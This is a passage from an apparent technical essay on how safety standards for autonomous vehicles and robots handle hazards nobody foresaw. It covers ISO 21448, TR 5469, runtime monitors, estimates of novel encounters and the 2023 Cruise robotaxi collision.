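| ISO/TS 5083 | Level 3 and 4 road vehicles | A fallback-ready user at level 3; otherwise trained users, service staff and first responders | Minimal risk condition |
| UL 4600 | Vehicles without a human driver | No driver; maintenance staff and others whose role the safety case must justify | Whatever the safety case shows to be acceptable |
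| IEEE 7009 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous systems of any kind | No fallback named in its scope | None named in its scope |
| IEEE P7009.1 (in development) | The same | An organisation with a safety management system | Open |
| UN draft Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Automated driving systems in general | A user in some vehicles | Mitigated risk condition, normally a full stop with the parking brake on |
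| IEC 62267 | Urban trains without a driver, on a closed track | An attendant on some trains; control room and rescue staff | Train stationary and protected by signals, or at a station for evacuation |

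## Situations that nobody foresaw

A metro operator can list nearly everything the driver used to do, because a fence keeps most surprises off the track. On an open road or in a family home, nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. An autonomous machine may have a backup computer and a plan for stopping safely, but its engineers could design both only for situations they had thought of.

### Three assumptions behind a hazard list

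Safety engineers usually start by listing what can go wrong. According to Fisher and colleagues, certification often assumes three things about that list:

- the set of possible hazards and failures is finite
- engineers can identify all of them beforehand
- the set does not change while the system is in service.

If these assumptions are true, engineers can assess and reduce each risk on the list, and a certifier can check the result. The assumptions fit a lift quite well, since it travels in one shaft and meets much the same conditions every day.

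Safety methods that rely on listing every hazard in advance fit a pavement delivery robot badly, because even a finite set of hazards can be far too large to list. If 20 factors describe the robot's surroundings, such as the light, the slope and the speed of the nearest person, and each has five possible values, there are about 95 trillion combinations. A simulator that ran a thousand of them a second would need about 3,000 years to finish. Even then, it would miss any hazard that depends on a factor nobody included, such as a garden hose across the pavement.

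The set of situations a machine may meet also changes, for example when people start riding electric scooters or a city redesigns its crossings. Robots that keep learning make this worse, because engineers are then unsure how the machine will behave as well as what it will meet. BS 8611 suggests repeat assessments for such robots. Fisher and colleagues warn that existing methods will impose the three assumptions on more sophisticated systems, and so hold back their use in all but the most static environments.

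### How a driver conceals the gaps

An incomplete list of situations matters less when a person deals with the ones left out. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars has steering assistance, and each car drives 10,000 km a year. Once in every 10,000 km, a car meets a situation its engineers did not list and steers towards the edge of the road. Drivers correct this 999 times out of 1,000, so the fleet has one crash a year. Without drivers, the same cars would have 1,000 crashes a year if nothing else prevented them.

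Drivers can also keep a system's failures in unforeseen situations out of the records. If drivers correct 999 out of 1,000 failures and the other causes a crash, the manufacturer hears only about the crash, unless the cars record the corrections. Investigators may even attribute that crash to driver inattention. A developer who removes the driver because the fleet has a good safety record is therefore relying on a record that depended on drivers correcting the system.

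The controllability rating in ISO 26262 covers only the driver's ability to handle faults listed in the hazard analysis. It leaves out the driver's help with everything else, including situations nobody foresaw, so the rating does not change when that help is lost.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, addresses part of this problem. It covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, whereas ISO 26262 covers faults that make a car depart from its intended function, which is presumed safe.

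In one of its examples, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The system has a "functional insufficiency", here a limited ability to recognise objects. A "triggering condition", the circumstances that cause the mistake, activates this insufficiency. The braking can cause harm only in a situation that makes it dangerous, such as when a lorry is close behind.

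The insufficiency can also be in the specification. A car may fail to handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified how it should. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at any point in the system's life, so the standard allows for insufficiencies that the developers have not identified.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. For the emergency braking system, the areas might contain:

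| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A parked car ahead in daylight | A sign on a bend that the system mistakes for a car |
| Unknown | A carnival float, for which the system would brake correctly | A lorry carrying road signs, before anyone has thought of one |

Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. Suppose a test driver happens to follow a lorry loaded with road signs and the car brakes unnecessarily. The scenario is now known and hazardous. The developers can improve the recognition software, restrict where the function works, or have the car hand control to the driver. Once tests show that the change works, the scenario moves to the known area that is not hazardous.

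Finding unknown hazardous scenarios is harder, because developers can't write a test for a scenario they haven't thought of. They can vary known scenarios at random in simulation, or drive long distances and see what happens. ISO gives an endurance run without hazardous behaviour as an example of a validation target. If hazardous events occur at random, a developer who wants 95% confidence that there is less than one per 10 million km has to drive about 30 million km without a hazardous event. A hundred test cars that each cover 100,000 km a year would need three years. For a limit of one per 100 million km, the same fleet would need 30 years, and any significant software change in that time would weaken the earlier evidence.

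The search therefore has to continue after the cars go on sale. The 2022 edition added a clause on this phase, which includes monitoring vehicles on the road for incidents. It also extended the standard to all levels of driving automation.

The standard still includes two options that rely on a driver, so neither helps a driverless car. The first is "Handing over authority", one of the standard's headings for measures to improve safety. The second is that developers may support a limit on acceptable behaviour by comparing it with something drivers can already control. For example, they may compare an unwanted steering correction with a gust of wind.

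In another of ISO's examples, a level 2 car steers along the wrong path, but this causes harm only if the driver is inattentive and the camera monitoring the driver fails to detect the inattention. A driverless car has neither safeguard, so the wrong path alone may cause harm.

### Estimating what the log has missed

A company can use its fleet's records to estimate how often new situations will appear, but not to identify which situations are missing. Suppose it has logged 1,000,000 encounters and sorted them into types, such as "cyclist overtakes on the right", and 200 of the encounters belong to types that appear only once.

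Now take one encounter out of the log at random and ask whether the remaining records contain another of its type. They do not if it was one of the 200, so the chance is 200 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 5,000. The next encounter on the road is in nearly the same position as the one removed. About 1 in 5,000 future encounters will therefore be of a new type. Statisticians call this a Good–Turing estimate. For a fleet with 50,000 encounters a day, it gives:

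50,000 ÷ 5,000 = 10 encounters of a new type a day.

Chance affects the estimate only moderately, and much less than the assumptions behind it do. If another 100 types appear exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 8 to 12 a day.

Using logged encounters to predict future ones assumes that the future ones come independently from the same mix. A log from a dry summer provides little information about the first snowfall, and the San Francisco power cut presented hundreds of cars with the same unusual conditions at once.

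The estimate also depends on how broadly the types are defined. A pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car does not count as new if the type is simply "person in the road", but almost every encounter does if the types include details such as coat colour. A useful definition groups encounters that call for the same response, but developers may not know in advance which ones do.

The log must also describe each encounter correctly. If software records an overturned trailer as an ordinary parked vehicle, the company will not count the encounter as new. People can review samples of the recordings, but they will probably miss some rare cases.

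A new encounter is not necessarily dangerous. If one in 1,000 leads to a dangerous action, this fleet can expect a dangerous action about every 100 days. The company would need separate evidence for that fraction.

More driving lowers the rate at which new types appear, though often slowly. In another invented log, with ten million encounters, 1,000 belong to types seen only once. The rate is then 1 in 10,000, so ten times as much data has only halved it. Fisher and colleagues point out that engineers who build a model of a system's behaviour from its recorded runs can prove nothing about runs they have not observed. The estimate is a useful supplement to such verification because it indicates how much the logs are missing.

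### What the documents on AI add

Three documents apply these ideas to AI. The most general is the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

Machine learning makes it harder to find the situations missing from the list. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a behaviour back to a line in the specification, but in machine learning the choice of training data largely replaces the specification. TR 5469 states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." Further training can even make a model worse at handling rare but real cases, because common examples carry more weight.

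The report also explains how a system can become unsafe without anyone changing it. In "data drift", the inputs start to differ from the training data, perhaps because of a change of season or a replacement sensor. In "concept drift", the correct response to an input changes. For example, a model might learn the minimum safe distance between a worker and a machine. If the factory later runs the machine faster, the sensor readings look the same but the old distance is too short. Either kind of drift breaks the assumption that hazards stay the same in service.

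TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II also needs other methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, no known set of methods reduced the risk enough when the report appeared. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses a similar three-way division.

A second scale describes what the AI is used for. At level A, it is part of a safety-related system during operation. At level B, engineers use it only to develop such a system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, engineers have separated it from the safety function so that it has no effect on it. In the report's example scheme, existing methods are enough for any class of AI at level D, and only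 systems at that level may keep learning during operation.

Unforeseen situations give designers a strong reason to put a separate, non-AI safety function around the AI. A warehouse robot can plan its route with a neural network if a conventional scanner and brake independently prevent collisions. This separation is much harder in a car that needs machine learning to tell a child from a plastic bag, because the safety function needs that information too.

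A person can also supervise the AI, but TR 5469 warns that this sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an automated car drives very carefully on black ice. The driver cannot see the ice, does not understand why the car is so slow, and takes control.

The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this material into requirements (Part 1), guidance (Part 2) and examples (Part 3). According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, the original proposal, the series is needed because general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the proposal for Part 2, describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts. Part 1 covers AI within safety functions and non-AI functions that keep an AI system safe, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*,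 a project entry from the German standards body.

The project entry for Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The draft of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for Class II software, and voting on Part 1 of IEC 61508 closes in November 2026. IEC 61508 could therefore be ready before all the parts of TS 22440 that it refers to are.

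*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in cars and adapts the backup arrangements in TR 5469. Developers have to build an assurance argument for their own project, much like the safety case in UL 4600. The document does not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, because uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast.

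PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, for which it relies on ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or standards such as ISO/TS 5083. It has a clause on measures during operation, with headings for collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining and re-approving the AI. The document is already being reworked: in February 2026, ISO listed proposals for two new parts, on definitions and on general requirements (ISO, 2026).

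### What a monitor can catch in a new situation

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and intervenes when it detects a problem. TR 5469 describes several arrangements. One switches to a simpler backup controller or cuts the power. Another, sometimes called a safety cage, confines the AI to a range of safe actions. Developers can also run several AI models and have them vote, although models trained on the same data may fail in the same situations.

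A monitor can make a situation safer without recognising it. For example, a warehouse robot might move at 2 m/s, need 0.2 seconds to react and brake at 2 m/s². It would travel 0.4 metres before it began to brake and another metre while braking. A conventional monitor can therefore stop the robot whenever a scanner detects anything within 1.4 metres plus a margin.

| Situation missing from the hazard list | What the monitor does |
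|---|---|
| Someone has stacked chairs in the aisle | Stops the robot, without identifying the chairs |
| Forklift tines stick out above the scanner's beam | Nothing, because the scanner does not detect them |
| A floor hatch is open | Nothing, because there is no object to detect |
| The robot has stopped in a fire exit during an evacuation | Nothing, because its rule concerns only distance |

The monitor works in the first case because its rule covers any solid object in the scanner's view. It fails in the other cases because they involve something the sensor can't measure or the rule doesn't cover. The engineers still have to foresee the kind of harm, though no longer every object.

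The monitor also has to act while a safe state is still within reach, so a warning at one metre would be too late for this robot. A larger margin helps with uncertain situations but makes the robot stop more often. If the limits are too tight, the AI ends up behaving like the limiter, as TR 5469 points out, and adds little benefit.

Some monitors check whether an input resembles the training data. Setting limits on each measurement separately is unlikely to be enough, because the data may include dark roads and flooded roads but no dark, flooded ones. Each measurement from a dark, flooded road would then fall within its limits. A monitor can also use the model's confidence score, but classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

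False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. Suppose it catches 95% of encounters of a new type but also reacts to 1% of familiar ones. In the fleet with 50,000 encounters a day, it would catch 9 or 10 of the 10 new ones and raise about 500 false alarms, so about one alarm in 50 would be justified. If every alarm made a car stop in traffic, the monitor could cause more harm than it prevented. Slowing down or leaving more distance to other vehicles would be a better first response.

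Even a correct alarm indicates only that something is unfamiliar, not what the machine should do next. The usual fallback may be the wrong choice.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

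Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise also filed a recall notice with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in November 2023. Together, the report and the notice show how the fallback went wrong.

The car detected the collision, but its software classified it as a side impact, although the car had run over the pedestrian from the front. The software therefore made the car pull over to clear the road, its programmed response to that kind of side impact. The pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the side cameras, but the software did not classify or track her. The car stopped after a check detected abnormal wheel movement, but the check did not identify what was causing that movement.

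Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software had misidentified the collision, so it moved the car towards a minimal risk condition as designed, which was the wrong response to what had happened. A more reliable motor or a second computer running the same software would not have helped.

Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. The driver would not need training for this sequence of events, because the rule "find out what you hit before you move" covers it and many other collisions that nobody has listed. Fisher and colleagues want regulators and standards to describe such unwritten professional behaviour more precisely.

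The two-stage collision was rare, but an engineer can anticipate that someone might end up under a car without predicting how. The case is therefore weaker evidence that the future is unforeseeable than it first appears. A monitor could have blocked the pull-over if the car could no longer locate a pedestrian it had detected just before the impact. This rule would sometimes keep a car in traffic unnecessarily, but avoiding this kind of injury justifies that.

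Test driving might easily have missed the problem. Cruise estimated that without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without anyone at the wheel. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%. A clean record up to 1 October would therefore have been likely even with the problem present, and so weak evidence of safety.

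Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision. In ISO 21448's terms, the scenario had become known, and the company could deal with it. But field monitoring depends on companies reporting what happened. NHTSA found that Cruise's initial crash reports had left out the dragging, and Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

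### Are restrictions, monitoring and updates enough?

One view is that no standard can cover the unforeseen, since its tests and safety measures can only address what somebody has thought of. The recent documents partly concede this. TR 5469 says it is difficult to ensure that a model reacts appropriately to every possible state of a complex, changing environment, and that the resulting uncertainty is beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments. Farrell and colleagues' 2026 tests of space-robot monitors also support this view, because the monitors detected faults that the team itself had introduced.

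The opposing view is that standards do not need to foresee everything. Developers can restrict the machine to a manageable environment, monitor what happens there and update the software when something new appears. Aviation and driverless metros have become very safe in much this way, even though nobody proved that their hazard lists were complete.

Restriction works best where the operator controls access, as in a quarry or on a metro line. It did not prevent the Cruise collision, which happened on a public road within the area and conditions in which the robotaxi was meant to work.

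One clear advantage of updates over human experience is that a company can correct every car after a single event. Suppose there are 100 unknown hazards, each causing a serious accident once per 100 million km on average, and the company completely removes each one after its first accident.

| Fleet's yearly distance | Hazards left after 1 year | Hazards left after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million km | 37 | 5 |
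| 10 million km | 90 | 74 |

The large fleet becomes safer quickly, but it has 63 serious accidents in its first year. If the company first learns of a hazard from an accident rather than a near miss, updating comes too late to prevent that accident.

Small fleets learn slowly unless they share what they find. Ten companies that each drive 10 million km a year and keep their findings to themselves would have about 259 of these accidents in three years. If they shared every finding and all fixed each problem immediately, they would have about 95. Real updates are slower and can introduce new hazards, so both figures are too low. The difference between them is a good reason for standards and regulators to require companies to share reports of new hazards, including those that hurt nobody.

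The UN draft would require companies to report failed fallbacks, a duty that SAE criticised. Under this rule, a car that pulled over as Cruise's did, but completed the manoeuvre, might count as having reached its mitigated risk condition. The collision would probably be reported under another rule, but the fallback could still appear in the statistics as a success.

Experience with smaller events can also give false confidence about larger ones. Waymo had encountered power cuts before the one in San Francisco, but that one was much larger. A hazard list that included "traffic lights out" would have looked complete even if it didn't consider the scale of the outage.

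Standards cannot guarantee safety in situations that nobody foresaw, but they can require a machine to check the assumptions behind a fallback before carrying it out. The Cruise car needed to check that the space beneath it was clear, and a train that continues to the next station during a fire needs to check that the track ahead is clear. Engineers can list such conditions for each manoeuvre without listing every event that might violate them. Because there are few manoeuvres, the list of conditions is much more likely to be complete than a list of events.

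Some situations will meet every written condition for a response and still need a different one. Fisher and colleagues propose a layer of principles for these situations, but a general principle such as "do not make an injury worse" helps only if the machine can recognise that someone is injured. Where it cannot, the developer has to show that such cases are rare enough to accept. That requires evidence of how often new situations arise and what share of them turn out to be dangerous, and both figures will be uncertain for a new service on public roads.
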